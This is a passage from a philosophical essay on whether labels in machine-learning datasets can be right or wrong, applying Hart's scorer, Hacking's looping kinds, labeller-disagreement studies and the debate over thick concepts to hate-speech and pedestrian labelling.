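Officials pose the hardest problem for this argument, because saying that something is so sometimes makes it so. In baseball, a pitch is a strike if the umpire calls it a strike. The philosopher Ásta uses this example to explain her view that people have social properties because others confer them. In a review of her book, Tsou lists the five parts of a conferral: the property conferred, the subjects who confer it, the attitudes or actions by which they do so, the context, and the base property, which is the feature the conferrers are trying to detect.

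The base property of a strike is the path of the ball. The umpire can be wrong about the path, but the call still makes the pitch a strike. Khalidi describes permanent residence similarly. Officials may wrongly believe that an applicant has a criminal record, but their decision usually still determines whether she is a permanent resident.

Ásta designed her account for categories of people, such as gender and race. She distinguishes statuses conferred by institutions from informal ones conferred in everyday encounters, where a person can be treated as a member of a group merely because others take them for one. Targets of hate speech can be chosen in the same way. For example, a citizen whom strangers take for a migrant may get the same abuse as a migrant. A labeller who dismissed that abuse because the victim was a citizen would be relying on the wrong fact, unless the guide defined the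 group by legal status.

Ásta's account fits hate speech itself less well. She accepts that it doesn't cover recessions, because an economy can be in recession whatever anyone thinks, and degrading speech in the broad sense seems to be like recessions in this respect. People can confer the status "removed for hate speech" on a post by ruling on it, but they can't confer what the post says about migrants, which is part of the base property.

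Labellers can be wrong about hate speech, because their labels don't determine what counts as hate speech. A label in a training set doesn't usually even determine whether a post is removed. When a company does give someone the final decision, that person can still be mistaken. Hart makes this point about the official scorer in a game, whose rulings are final but can be wrong.

The legal philosopher Hart discusses the scorer in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, where he answers the claim that the law is simply whatever the courts say it is. He imagines a game that begins without a scorer. The players apply the scoring rule themselves, usually agree, and have few disputes they cannot resolve. Then they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. From then on, a player's view of the score has no effect on the result, and in that sense the score is what the scorer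 says it is.

The scoring rule has not changed, however, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. A drunk or careless scorer may record a run when the batsman never moved. The run counts even though the ruling is wrong, so in Hart's terms the scorer's rulings are final but not infallible.

He contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. The scorer in that game could not be right or wrong. A player who announced the score could only be predicting the scorer's ruling, whereas in the ordinary game the player applies the same rule as the scorer, but without the scorer's authority.

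Suppose a platform's written rule bans comparing migrants to vermin, but a reviewer leaves up a post calling migrants an infestation, and the last appeal fails. The post's official status is "allowed", but a labeller who marks it as a breach is still right, because the post does what the rule prohibits. If the policy said only "we remove whatever our reviewers find unacceptable", it would be a case of scorer's discretion. A labeller could then only predict the reviewers' decisions, and would be wrong only if the prediction was wrong.

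The labelling instructions therefore have to specify whether labellers should record the ruling or apply the rule. Developers can easily overlook this when they use a platform's past removals as training data. A program trained on those removals learns to predict reviewers' decisions, including the careless ones, so an output that counts as an error may be correct under the written policy. Every test against ground truth has a similar problem. It counts any difference from the recorded label as an error, but the labeller may have been wrong, whether by misdrawing a stop line or misreading a post.

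For Hart, a rule has a core of settled meaning that the scorer must follow and an area of "open texture" where the scorer must choose. The infestation post lies in the core of a rule against comparing migrants to vermin. If a migrant posts the same insult to quote what someone said to her, her post lies in the open area, unless the rule covers quotation. Until someone with authority decides about quotations, one labeller could flag her post and another pass it without either misreading the rule.

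At these edges, Hart gives courts a bigger role than he gives scorers, because a court's ruling becomes a precedent while a scorer's ruling decides only one game. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* points out that he accepts that courts make rules at the margin and denies only that this turns judging into scorer's discretion. The people who maintain a labelling guide are like courts in this respect. When they add a decision about quoted insults, they create a standard by which later labels can be wrong.

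Hart adds that officials' rulings can be final but fallible only while most officials follow the rule and treat departures from it as mistakes. A few bad rulings do not end a cricket match, but if the scorer constantly ignores the scoring rule and the players go along with it, they are no longer playing cricket. Suppose the platform's reviewers leave up nearly every post comparing people to vermin, and nobody in the company reverses them or complains. The ban on such comparisons is then no longer in force, and a labeller who applies it is right about the policy's wording but wrong about what the platform prohibits. So whether labellers have a rule to be wrong about is partly an empirical question, and the company's response to its own errors is good evidence.

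### Categories whose members react

A labeller may be right today about a class that will have changed by next year. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that many classifications of people change in this way. In *Kinds of People* (2007), he describes how classifications affect the people classified, and how the effects on those people then change the classifications. He calls this the looping effect in *Making Up People* (London Review of Books), where he describes kinds of people as "moving targets" because investigating them changes them.

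*Capricious Kinds* (Laimann, 2020) divides the loop into two phases and illustrates them with Hacking's account of schizophrenia. People first change what they do in response to a classification, and experts then revise the classification to fit. When the diagnosis was new, doctors considered hearing voices a minor symptom that was not specific to schizophrenia. Patients therefore reported voices freely, and about thirty years later doctors made them a major criterion. As the diagnosis became less fashionable, patients stopped reporting voices, and doctors gave the symptom less weight again.

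Hacking concluded that only human kinds interact with their classifications in this way, and that kinds which do so cannot be natural kinds, the kinds that the natural sciences study. Critics reject both conclusions. Laimann reports Khalidi's counterexample of domestic dogs. People bred the wolves they classified as tame, the animals became tamer, and people revised the classification to match, first separating dogs from wolves and later one breed from another.

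Hacking replied that dogs are unaware of how people classify them. But he had also allowed that young children and people with severe autism could take part in looping through their families, without being aware of the classification themselves. Critics add that, even if only humans have this awareness, he has not explained why it should matter so much. Tsou (2025) also criticises Hacking's arguments from looping, including the claim that looping makes the objects of human science inherently unstable.

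Laimann thinks both sides pay too much attention to instability. Some loops make a class more stable because people conform to the description. Scientists also cope well with change that they understand. For example, water's boiling point varies with pressure, but water is still a perfectly good kind. She thinks many human kinds cause trouble because they combine a base kind with a social status, and the status affects behaviour through mechanisms that are hard to understand and predict. She calls such kinds capricious.

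Hate speech can be subject to looping, because people may change what they write in response to how it is classified. If a platform removes posts containing "infestation", some writers will switch to a word that its guide does not mention, and the platform will have to add that word. Users may also adopt the platform's definition. If it removes only posts with slurs, they may come to think of hate speech as slurs and report nothing else, and their reports will seem to confirm the guide. In Laimann's terms, the coded posts combine what the words convey about a group with the status of being banned, and writers react to the ban.

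Labels can still be right or wrong. A label can correctly describe what a post meant when someone wrote it, and an outdated guide produces errors because it misses that meaning. Looping also doesn't separate social classes from physical ones. Someone who posts instructions for making a bomb has the same motive to disguise them as someone who posts hate speech, although whether the bomb would work doesn't depend on society. Pedestrians rarely try to avoid detection by a car. Looping depends on whether the people behind the items know about the classification and gain by escaping it.

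### Harm categories that rest on physical facts

Instructions for making weapons are a difficult case for the view that all harm categories are social. Whether a sequence of steps produces a working explosive is a question of chemistry, so a platform, a court and every reader could agree that the recipe works and still be wrong. Readers need language to understand the recipe, but whether it works does not depend on language. Searle made the same point about the distance to the sun, which we need language to state.

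Parts of this category are social. Searle holds that an object is a screwdriver only because people use it or made it as one, while it has its mass and composition regardless. "Weapon" works similarly. A chemical can kill whatever anyone intends, but calling a container of it a weapon refers to somebody's purpose. Guide writers must also decide how much detail turns a description into instructions. These are choices about the boundary, like whether a wheelchair user is a pedestrian, and most of the labeller's work still concerns physical facts. Two labellers who know no chemistry may agree about a recipe and both be wrong, so a company would do better to ask a chemist than to add a third labeller.

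Other harm categories combine physical and social facts. If someone falsely writes that a restaurant has rats in its kitchen, the absence of rats is a physical fact, the restaurant's reputation depends on what its neighbours think, and legislatures and courts decide when the writer has to pay damages. A labeller who understands the law could still be wrong about whether there were rats. Whether a message is a threat depends on what the speaker meant or on how the recipient understood it, and whoever defines the category has to specify which.

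For classes from both fields, the last column of the table lists the people whose attitudes or decisions could move an item into or out of the class without any change in the item itself. Definitions vary, so each row uses a common one. No row lists anyone in their role as labeller.

| Class | What fixes membership | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | a human being on foot, with a chosen boundary for wheelchairs, scooters and so on | the guide's writers, at the boundary |
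| Traffic sign | an authority put up the object to direct road users | the road authority |
| Drivable space | ground that can carry a car, and permission to drive there | the road authority, for the permission |
| Hate speech | what the words convey about a group and, in many definitions, whether the group is on a protected list | the readers whose usage gives the words their meaning; the legislature or platform that keeps the list |
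| Harassment | a pattern of conduct that its target does not want | the target; whoever decides how much conduct is enough |
| Defamation | a false claim that damages a reputation, under conditions set by law | the people whose opinion makes up the reputation; legislatures and courts |
| Threats | words that express an intention to do harm, as meant or as understood | speakers of the language; whoever chooses between the two readings |
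| Instructions for making weapons | whether the steps would produce a working device, with a chosen threshold of detail | the guide's writers, for the threshold and the list of devices |

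## What does disagreement between labellers show?

Suppose seven of ten labellers put an item in the class and three leave it out. The item might be a dark shape beside a road or the post about migrants. Developers can draw different conclusions from the vote depending on whether each labeller is reporting a fact, expressing an opinion or applying a rule.

### Three readings of a 7–3 vote

If the labels are noisy observations, there is a fact about the item, and each labeller reports it with some chance of error. Suppose each labeller is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and the item was as likely to belong to the class as not before anyone looked at it. A "yes" is then four times as likely if the item belongs (0.8) as if it does not (0.2), and a "no" is four times as likely if it does not. The three "no" labels cancel three of the "yes" labels, which leaves four:

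odds that the item belongs to the class = 4⁷ / 4³ = 4⁴ = 256 to 1

On this reading, the majority is almost certainly right. The three dissenters are unsurprising, because ten labellers of this accuracy will produce three or more wrong labels on about a third of items.

The odds depend heavily on the assumptions. Labellers who are right only 60% of the time give odds of about 5 to 1. If only one item in a thousand belongs to the class, the same vote by labellers who are right 80% of the time gives odds of about 4 to 1 against the item belonging to it. And if one misleading shadow fooled all seven, their labels carry little more weight than a single label. Dawid–Skene models, which Kucharski describes in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, allow labellers to differ in reliability but still assume one underlying label per item. All these calculations assume that a right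 label exists, so none of them can be evidence that it does.

If the labels are answers to an opinion poll, labellers can disagree without any of them being wrong. A vote of seven to three is then an estimate that 70% of some population would put the item in the class. With only ten labellers, the 95% interval runs from roughly 35% to 93%, so the true figure could easily be below half. A hundred labellers who split 70 to 30 would narrow the interval to about 60% to 79%. Both intervals assume that the labellers are a random sample of the population, which people who sign up for online piecework may not be.

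The choice between these two readings can greatly change a training label. Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, reports that Google's Perspective API, a commercial classifier of abusive text, treats labels like a poll during training, so a text that 3 of 10 labellers find toxic gets a toxicity score of 0.3. If the same ten labels were treated as noisy observations under the assumptions above, the probability that the text is toxic would be 1 in 257, or about 0.004.

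When labellers apply a written rule, each label has to be checked against the rule, because the vote does not establish which labels are correct. Suppose the rule bans comparing protected groups to vermin. If the platform's list of protected groups includes migrants, the seven labellers who flagged the infestation post are right, and they would be right even if only three of them had flagged it. If the list omits migrants, the three who passed the post are right. A majority of careful labellers is some evidence of what the rule requires, but people who misread a rule often misread it in the same way, and developers can consult the rule itself.

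### Which reading suits which class

The meaning of disagreement between labellers depends more on the question they answer than on the class they are labelling. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways of collecting labels. Descriptive labelling asks people for their own views, so disagreement may show a real difference in beliefs. Prescriptive labelling asks everyone to apply one written rule, so disagreement means that somebody misapplied the rule or that the rule is inadequate. They think researchers studying beliefs about hate speech need descriptive labels, and companies enforcing a content policy need prescriptive ones.

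They criticise datasets that follow neither approach clearly, and found two among the 11 English-language datasets of hate speech and other abuse that they examined. One gave labellers detailed criteria, but these included whether a tweet uses a "problematic" hashtag, which is a matter of opinion. When instructions mix rules and opinions like this, nobody can tell whether a 7–3 vote comes from different beliefs or from mistakes.

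When a figure is too dark or distant to make out, disagreement over whether it is a pedestrian fits noisy observation, because either a person was there or nobody was. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) discusses the borderline case of a cyclist waiting at a traffic light and describes a common rule that anyone with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian. Once labellers have that rule, they can classify the cyclist by applying it. If a parked car hides the cyclist's feet, labellers may again disagree about what they see, this time about whether a foot is on the ground. If the labelling guide has no rule for a case, disagreement reveals the gap, and collecting more votes will not fill it.

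Reading disagreement as a poll rarely suits pedestrians, because the share of the public that would call someone a pedestrian is of little use in driving a car. For hate speech, all three readings have uses. A labeller can make an error of observation by misreading the infestation post as a complaint about rats in a hostel. A poll can measure whether readers find the post hateful, but whether it breaks a platform's ban is a question about a rule.

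The three people who labelled a post not hateful in a 7–3 vote may each have had a different reason. One may have thought the post was about rats, another may have thought the policy does not protect migrants, and the third may have understood both the post and the policy and not found the post hateful. The vote count does not distinguish these reasons, but asking the three to explain their labels would. Asking them to label the post again a month later would help a little, since a careless slip is less likely to recur than a settled opinion.

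### The case against a single right label

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for one right label. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argue that, outside mathematics, truth is relative and most closely related to agreement. Their evidence comes mostly from a task in which people read sentences, many of them medical, and chose the relation each sentence expressed between two terms. One sentence linked a group of drugs to a disease in patients with kidney failure. Some labellers chose "cause" and others "side effect". The two relations have different definitions, but neither experts nor non-experts could reliably tell which one a sentence expressed. Aroyo and Welty conclude that the correct label for the sentence about the drugs is a matter of opinion.

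Aroyo and Welty show that the amount of disagreement is informative. Nobody disagreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first treatment for typhus. A sentence about using DDT against the insects that carry typhus, when antibiotics were scarce, split the labellers because it only hints that antibiotics treat the disease. A single label for each sentence would hide this difference, so Aroyo and Welty keep the whole distribution of labels. In their experiments, the distribution became stable with about 15 labellers per sentence.

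Other researchers have developed this position under the name perspectivism. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish two versions. In weak perspectivism, researchers collect many labels for each item and then combine them, for instance by majority vote. In strong perspectivism, they keep all the labels through training and testing, so a 7–3 split is not reduced to a single label. Cabitza and colleagues extend the argument to tasks that people usually consider objective. In one radiology study, 13 experts diagnosed 427 images, and no expert agreed with the majority on more than 89% of them. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), in a review of research on labelling, call the usual idea of ground truth a "positivistic fallacy" because it treats disagreement between people as technical noise.

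The radiology result is weak evidence against a single truth, because a patient either has a fracture or does not, however the 13 experts vote. Cabitza and colleagues themselves write that some items are so complex that most labellers get them wrong and the real experts are a minority. Labellers can only get an item wrong if it has a correct answer.

Aroyo and Welty face a similar difficulty. One of their example sentences says only that a doctor identified the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. Medical experts marked it as expressing a causal relation because they knew that haemophilia causes the disease. Crowdworkers read the sentence more literally and marked no relation. Aroyo and Welty sensibly count this against the experts, but that means the experts were wrong about what the sentence expresses.

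Their way of scoring labellers also relies on agreement. It rates people as low-quality workers if they consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other labeller. This catches people who click at random, but it would also catch a chemist among nine laypeople who are judging whether a bomb recipe works. If agreement determined truth, the chemist would be wrong until enough of the others changed their minds.

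They also argue that labels expire. In their example, labellers looking for mentions of terrorists would have called Osama bin Laden a hero in the 1990s and a terrorist after 2001, and each label was valid at the time. But a label can change because the person has done something new or because people have learned more about him, and neither kind of change makes truth depend on agreement.

Perspectivism is more convincing when the labels record reactions. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which labellers who were not Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. That difference is a finding in a poll of how people react to posts, and a majority vote could erase the smaller group's view. But the same ratings are mistakes if the task is to identify posts that attack a protected group, because using a dialect attacks nobody. Developers can therefore keep every label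 without believing that every label is right. Dawid–Skene models also require the individual labels, although they assume that each item has one true label.

### Does a fuller definition remove disagreement?

Röttger and colleagues tested this with 60 crowdworkers in the UK, whom they assigned at random to three groups of 20. Each group had ten men and ten women. All three groups labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not hateful, and only the instructions differed:

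- The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?"
- The control group answered whether the post met the criteria for hate speech. Its instructions defined hate speech as abusive content that targets a protected group, or members of the group for belonging to it.
- The prescriptive group answered the same question as the control group but had detailed guidelines.

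| Group | Average agreement | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive (own view) | 73.9% | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Control (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Prescriptive (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 | 0.71 |

The last column comes from rearranging the formula for kappa:

chance agreement = (observed agreement − κ) / (1 − κ)

Chance agreement in the descriptive group was (0.739 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.67, so the observed agreement of 73.9% was only six or seven points better than chance. With two possible answers, chance agreement that high means that about four labels in five were the same answer. Chance agreement was nearly the same in all three groups, so the prescriptive group's higher kappa comes from more actual agreement, not from a change in how often people gave the more common answer. Pairs of labellers in the descriptive group disagreed about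 as often as if three of the twenty had dissented on every tweet. In the prescriptive group, the equivalent was less than one dissenter per tweet.

The short definition did not improve agreement. The control group also disagreed about much the same tweets as the descriptive group, which suggests that its members were relying on their own views. The definition still left them to decide what counts as abusive and which groups are protected.

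For this experiment, Röttger and colleagues chose only tweets on which three earlier labellers had split two to one, so agreement on an ordinary sample would probably be higher. They note that labellers can reach very high agreement on datasets of clear cases with minimal guidelines. They also tested only one set of guidelines, on English tweets, so the result shows that detailed guidelines can produce high agreement about hate speech but does not show that they usually do.

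*Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017), an earlier study of German tweets about refugees, also found no clear benefit from a definition. Of the 56 people who judged 20 tweets, 25 saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet and 31 saw no definition. Agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa, but usable with any number of labellers), ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 and was not consistently higher in the group with the definition. Even the researchers, who knew the definitions in the literature, had reached only 0.38 on a larger set of tweets. They cite a recommended minimum of 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty is acceptable.

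Twitter's definition was closer to Röttger and colleagues' short definition than to their detailed guidelines. It banned attacks on people because of characteristics such as national origin and religion, but it did not mention refugees or explain what an attack was. The two studies are therefore consistent.

People who saw the definition wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% in the other group, although the two groups' judgements of what was hate speech did not differ significantly. Those shown the definition also nearly always gave the same answer about whether a tweet was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it. Ross and colleagues think that these people brought their own opinion partly into line with the definition.

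Another of their results supports reading the labels as a poll. Individuals agreed poorly, but the share of people who called a tweet hate speech was strongly correlated across the two groups (r = 0.895). A group's percentage can therefore be a fairly stable measure of how hateful people find a tweet, even when any one person's label is a poor guide.

Experts can largely agree about offensive language. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024) reports kappas of 0.78, 0.68 and 0.73 for two experts who labelled offensive statements in German datasets, along with the statements' severity and targets. These scores are close to those of the crowdworkers with detailed guidelines. We cannot tell from the scores whether the experts agreed because of their instructions or because they already shared a view.

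Writing a detailed definition is difficult. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Microsoft researchers, compared three specifications of "hate-based rhetoric". The researchers adapted the first from an academic paper. A language model wrote the second from a single prompt. Several copies of the same model wrote the third by imitating a literature review and a discussion among experts. Each specification consisted of sentence patterns with slots, such as one for the target group, and a list of possible values for each slot.

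An expert on hateful content rated all three specifications 1 out of 5 for clarity. The faults were mostly in the drafting. One specification defined the target group by characteristics such as race, nationality and religion, but included migration status only in the list of values, so labellers could disagree about whether a post about migrants qualifies, depending on which they relied on. Another entry defined the value "race/ethnicity" as references to groups by race and ethnicity, which is circular. An editor could fix both faults, so the low scores are not evidence that hate speech is hard to define clearly.

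Only one expert in the study rated each concept, and both experts were co-authors, although neither helped produce the specifications. The adapted specification was reconstructed from prose, which may partly explain its low score. The researchers did not test whether clearer specifications produce better labels. They also studied digital empathy, meaning empathy in AI systems, and a different expert gave one specification of it 4 out of 5 for clarity. A social concept can therefore get a clear specification, at least in one expert's opinion.

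Agarwal and colleagues also applied the specifications of hate-based rhetoric to the same texts and measured how well one specification's labels predicted another's. A score of 1 means one set of labels fully determines the other, and 0 means it does not help predict the other. The scores ranged from 0.345 to 0.505. Developers who chose different specifications would draw different distinctions even if every labeller perfectly followed the specification they were given.

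Adding detail also has drawbacks. Schwirten and colleagues warn that labellers cannot remember all the rules in a long guide, so length itself causes errors. Aroyo and Welty say that crowdworkers will not read long guidelines, and that one set for a language-processing project took more than a year to write.

### How far people agree about images

Human labellers also disagree about pictures of ordinary objects. *Label Convergence* (Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, 2024) examines 5,000 images that have two independent sets of labels, taken from LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 classes of object. Labellers draw a box around each object and name its class. Detection software is usually scored by mean average precision, which is higher when a program finds more of the labelled objects and adds fewer false ones. The score is averaged over classes and over stricter and looser tests of how closely the boxes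 must overlap.

Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst treated one person's boxes as the program's output and the other person's as the ground truth, swapping the roles at random. They estimated that people score between 62.6 and 67.5 out of 100 against each other. The best program at the time scored 66.8. They treat the human range as a ceiling, because a program can hardly match contradictory labels better than people match one another. The ceiling applies to matching the labels, not to detecting the objects, and they note that a program could exceed it by learning the habits of the people who did most of the labelling.

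They also fitted a formula that relates this score, written as a fraction, to a version of Krippendorff's alpha for boxes:

score = 0.836 × alpha + 0.197

Solving the formula for alpha gives about 0.54 for LVIS, 0.74 for a set of document pages, and 0.33 for chest X-rays that three labellers had marked. The X-ray figure is in the same range as those for the German tweets. The comparison is rough, because alpha for boxes also falls when labellers miss an object or draw its edges differently, and the formula is only an approximation. But labellers can agree poorly even on things that exist independently of anyone's norms, so low agreement is not a sign that a category is social.

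The ceiling for pedestrians may be quite different from the one for LVIS, which covers more than a thousand classes, many of them rare. But the causes of disagreement are familiar. In one kitchen photograph, the two labellers disagreed about where one cupboard ended and the next began, whether a cupboard included its drawer, and whether a window was a cupboard. One labeller also missed a cupboard. A better guide could settle whether to include the drawer, but labelling the window as a cupboard was a mistake about the picture. The drawer shows that physical categories can also need conventions, although Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst suggest that vision differs from language because it usually aims at a single truth.

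Schwirten and colleagues tried removing ambiguous items instead of resolving them. They asked of each figure in a collection of street images whether it was a human being, and allowed the answers "yes", "no" and "can't tell". Their ambiguity score is:

ambiguity = 1 − 2 × (share of definite answers) × |share of "yes" among definite answers − ½|

A unanimous vote scores 0 and a 7–3 vote scores 0.6. Seven "yes" answers and three "can't tell" answers score 0.3. Collecting new answers for every image would have been expensive, so Schwirten and colleagues used a model to estimate the labellers' answers.

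A pedestrian detector trained without the figures that scored 0.65 or higher made fewer false detections but missed slightly more people. It did worse on heavily hidden people because many of the removed figures were partly hidden people. A car has reason to slow down for a pedestrian behind a van, even if ten labellers cannot agree that he is there. Their disagreement shows that the image is poor, but it does not affect whether the person is there.

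### Agreement on a bad definition

High agreement is weak evidence that a definition is right, because even a bad definition can produce it. Suppose a guide tells labellers to flag every post that contains the word "infestation". Two attentive labellers would reach a kappa close to 1. They would flag a pest-control advertisement and a migrant's post quoting an insult she had received, but pass a post calling migrants rats.

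The kappa of 0.78 in Röttger and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation. If the guidelines had said that migrants are not a protected group, labellers might have agreed just as well, and nearly all would have labelled the infestation post as not hateful. The figure shows only that the guidelines achieved their purpose of replacing the labellers' separate views with one.

Aroyo and Welty give a real example of guidelines that produce agreement on a doubtful label. The example sentence is "Monica Lewinsky came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital." Labelling guidelines from 2002 treated geographic relations as static, and so counted the sentence as placing her in the capital, although on an obvious reading she has left it. Aroyo and Welty say that precise guidelines remove disagreement without improving quality, because they make people choose labels they may not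 think valid. That is too strong as a general claim, since a rule about feet on the ground removes real confusion about cyclists. But labellers will disagree less if they follow a bad rule than if they notice that it is bad.

Pedestrian labelling has the same problem. The guide for *MOTChallenge* (2020), a test for software that tracks people in video, counts cyclists and skaters as targets, along with people who are walking or standing. Under the rule about feet on the ground, a moving cyclist is a rider. Two teams of labellers, each following a different guide, could agree perfectly among themselves, so their kappas would not help anyone choose between the guides.

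Röttger and colleagues value detailed guidelines partly because people can read them and object. Disagreement that appeared as a 7–3 vote under a vague question may disappear from the labels under a strict guide, while people outside the project still think the guide is wrong. A developer who looks only at the kappa would miss their objection.

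## Can a category built on values be described and learned?

A critic can call a labelling guide for hate speech wrong even when every labeller follows it perfectly, but the critic then needs to explain what a right guide would contain. One argument in moral philosophy, about words such as "cruel" that both describe an action and condemn it, implies that no guide could be complete. If the argument also applies to "demeaning" and "hateful", then defining a harm category is a different kind of task from defining "pedestrian", and better drafting won't remove the difference.

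### Words that describe and judge at once

Calling an action "good" or "wrong" evaluates it but reveals almost nothing else about it. Calling it "cruel", "tactful" or "courageous" also gives some idea of what happened. Philosophers call "good" and "wrong" thin concepts and "cruel" and "tactful" thick ones. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Bernard Williams, who introduced the phrase in 1985, described thick concepts as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". If a remark is cruel, that is normally a reason not to make it, and whether it is cruel depends on facts about the remark and the person who hears it.

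"Demeaning" is thick in this sense. Someone who calls the infestation post demeaning describes how it treats migrants and also objects to it. "Hate speech" is a less clear case because legislators can give it a technical meaning, but its definitions tend to rely on thick words. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (Bäumler, Blöcher and colleagues, 2025) covers 28 English datasets and uses an existing definition that begins "language that attacks or diminishes". A labeller who applies it to a joke about migrants has to decide whether the joke diminishes them, and that decision seems to include an evaluation.

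Developers would find it convenient to split a thick word into a description, which labellers could check, and an evaluation, which they could ignore. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, sets out the simplest way of doing this:

x is tactful if and only if x has T, and x is good because it has T

T stands for one or more features that people can detect without evaluating anything. For "demeaning", the evaluation is "bad" instead of "good", and T might be a list of patterns such as comparing a group to vermin. If "demeaning" can be split this way, a labeller who saw nothing wrong with demeaning people could still find every demeaning post by looking for T.

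### Why the list might never be finished

The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1981 that it may be impossible to describe a value category, such as cruelty, without relying on the value itself. He accepted that two actions cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some other way. If one remark is cruel and another is not, something else must distinguish them, such as the tone or the listener's circumstances. But it doesn't follow that all cruel remarks share a feature we could pick out without the idea of cruelty.

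In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen quotes an example from the philosopher Margaret Little. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, but a painful spinal tap is not. The cruel actions don't all involve physical pain, and the person who forgot the invitation didn't intend harm. "Unjustified hurt" might cover all three, but "unjustified" is an evaluation. Roberts makes the same point about tact. Leaving a conversation quietly can be tactful, and so can staying and interrupting to save someone from a blunder.

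Philosophers call the general claim the shapelessness thesis. Roberts uses "shape" to mean whatever all the things that fall under a concept have in common. According to the thesis, cruel actions have an evaluative shape, since they are all cruel, but no non-evaluative one, so there is no missing feature for a new word to name.

McDowell concluded that if cruelty is shapeless, an outsider who doesn't engage with a community's evaluations cannot learn to judge remarks as its members would, even after watching them judge a thousand. A developer who writes a list of demeaning patterns is in much the same position. The list will miss some demeaning posts and catch some innocent ones, like the migrant's post that quotes an insult, and each fix will leave other cases that nobody foresaw.

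This would be a real difference between hate speech and pedestrians if the shapelessness thesis were true, but the evidence for the thesis is thin. Roberts concedes that there is no knockdown argument for or against it, and McDowell himself was only trying to remove a prejudice against the idea.

Roberts also describes a rival analysis that explains why outsiders struggle without assuming shapelessness. On this analysis, the meaning of "tactful" specifies only a general sort of feature, such as showing concern for other people's feelings, and users of the word rely on evaluation to find the particular features that matter. A complete description may exist, but it isn't part of the word's meaning and would be very hard for an outsider to discover. So a description might match labellers' verdicts on "demeaning" even though they need judgement to apply the word.

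### The reply from patterns

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, reply to particularists, philosophers who deny that general principles connect descriptions of actions with moral verdicts. Jackson, Pettit and Smith point out how much our moral judgements depend on descriptive information. We learn that an action broke a promise and call it wrong. We then learn that doing so saved a life, and call it right. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we call it wrong again.

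Their argument from learning starts with the fact that people learn moral words from a finite number of examples and then apply them to new cases. If the examples had nothing descriptive in common, they would not help a learner judge the next case. Since people can judge new cases, the examples must share a pattern, even if nobody can state it.

How much this proves depends on what counts as a pattern. There are 100²⁸⁰, or 10⁵⁶⁰, possible posts of 280 characters drawn from a set of 100. If the right verdict depends on the text alone, not on who posted it or where, then some table lists the verdict for every post, with no evaluative words except the verdicts themselves. But a million labelled examples would fill in almost none of that table. To get new posts right, a learner needs a far shorter rule, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument gives a good reason to think that people have one.

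Defenders of shapelessness can answer that the short rule is evaluative, such as "flag whatever demeans". Dancy (1999), in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, accepts that people may learn from instances but denies that the instances must be similar in a way that only believers in general principles can accept.

This answer leaves a difficulty, because a human brain is a finite physical system, so some finite procedure must lead from the sounds and marks on a screen that it takes in to the verdicts it produces. This is a problem for the shapelessness thesis, whose defenders would have to deny that the procedure tracks any real resemblance among the cruel actions. It is less of a problem for particularism, which, as Roberts defines it, denies only that there are true and *useful* general principles. There may be a pattern that a brain or a computer can follow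 but that is too long and complicated for anyone to write as a usable definition in a labelling guide, so particularists and Jackson, Pettit and Smith could both be right.

Nobody has a complete written rule for recognising pedestrians in pixels, yet programs learn to detect them from examples. Väyrynen argues that many non-evaluative words are similarly hard to define. Philosophers have famously struggled to define "horse" and "red" in other terms, and the same seems to be true of "painful". He concludes that the difficulty of describing what cruel actions share may have nothing to do with evaluation. If he is right, shapelessness cannot show that harm categories differ in kind from physical ones, because both would be shapeless.

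His argument still leaves some difference between the two categories. An engineer who doesn't care about pedestrians' safety can learn to pick them out in photographs, but it is harder to imagine someone learning to pick out demeaning remarks with no idea of what it is to look down on people. Understanding an evaluation doesn't require sharing it, however. A historian can learn what counted as dishonourable in a duelling society while thinking the whole code absurd. Likewise, a labeller needs to understand why a remark demeans its target but doesn't need to object to it.

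### A classifier in the outsider's place

A classifier trained on labelled posts resembles McDowell's outsider because it has only the posts and the verdicts to go on. Its performance on new posts might therefore seem to test shapelessness. If it classified every new post correctly, its numerical settings would amount to an arithmetical description of the category, although no person could read it.

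Yet McDowell allowed for something like this when he wrote that people might coin a non-evaluative word for the right group of things but be able to learn it only through the evaluative word. The classifier's output depends on evaluation in a similar way, because people who understood "demeaning" had to supply the labels. So a defender of shapelessness could accept that a classifier was perfect and still deny that it had found any real resemblance among the posts. Failure would not settle the question either, because the program might have been too simple or had too few examples.

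The philosopher Guarini trained a neural network on verdicts about 59 moral cases and tested it on 267 others. In each case, Jack or Jill killed the other or allowed the other to die, with some motive and some consequence. The network learned to class the action as permissible or impermissible by adjusting its numerical connections until its outputs matched the verdicts. Dancy had suggested that such networks might show how people could learn right from wrong without moral principles.

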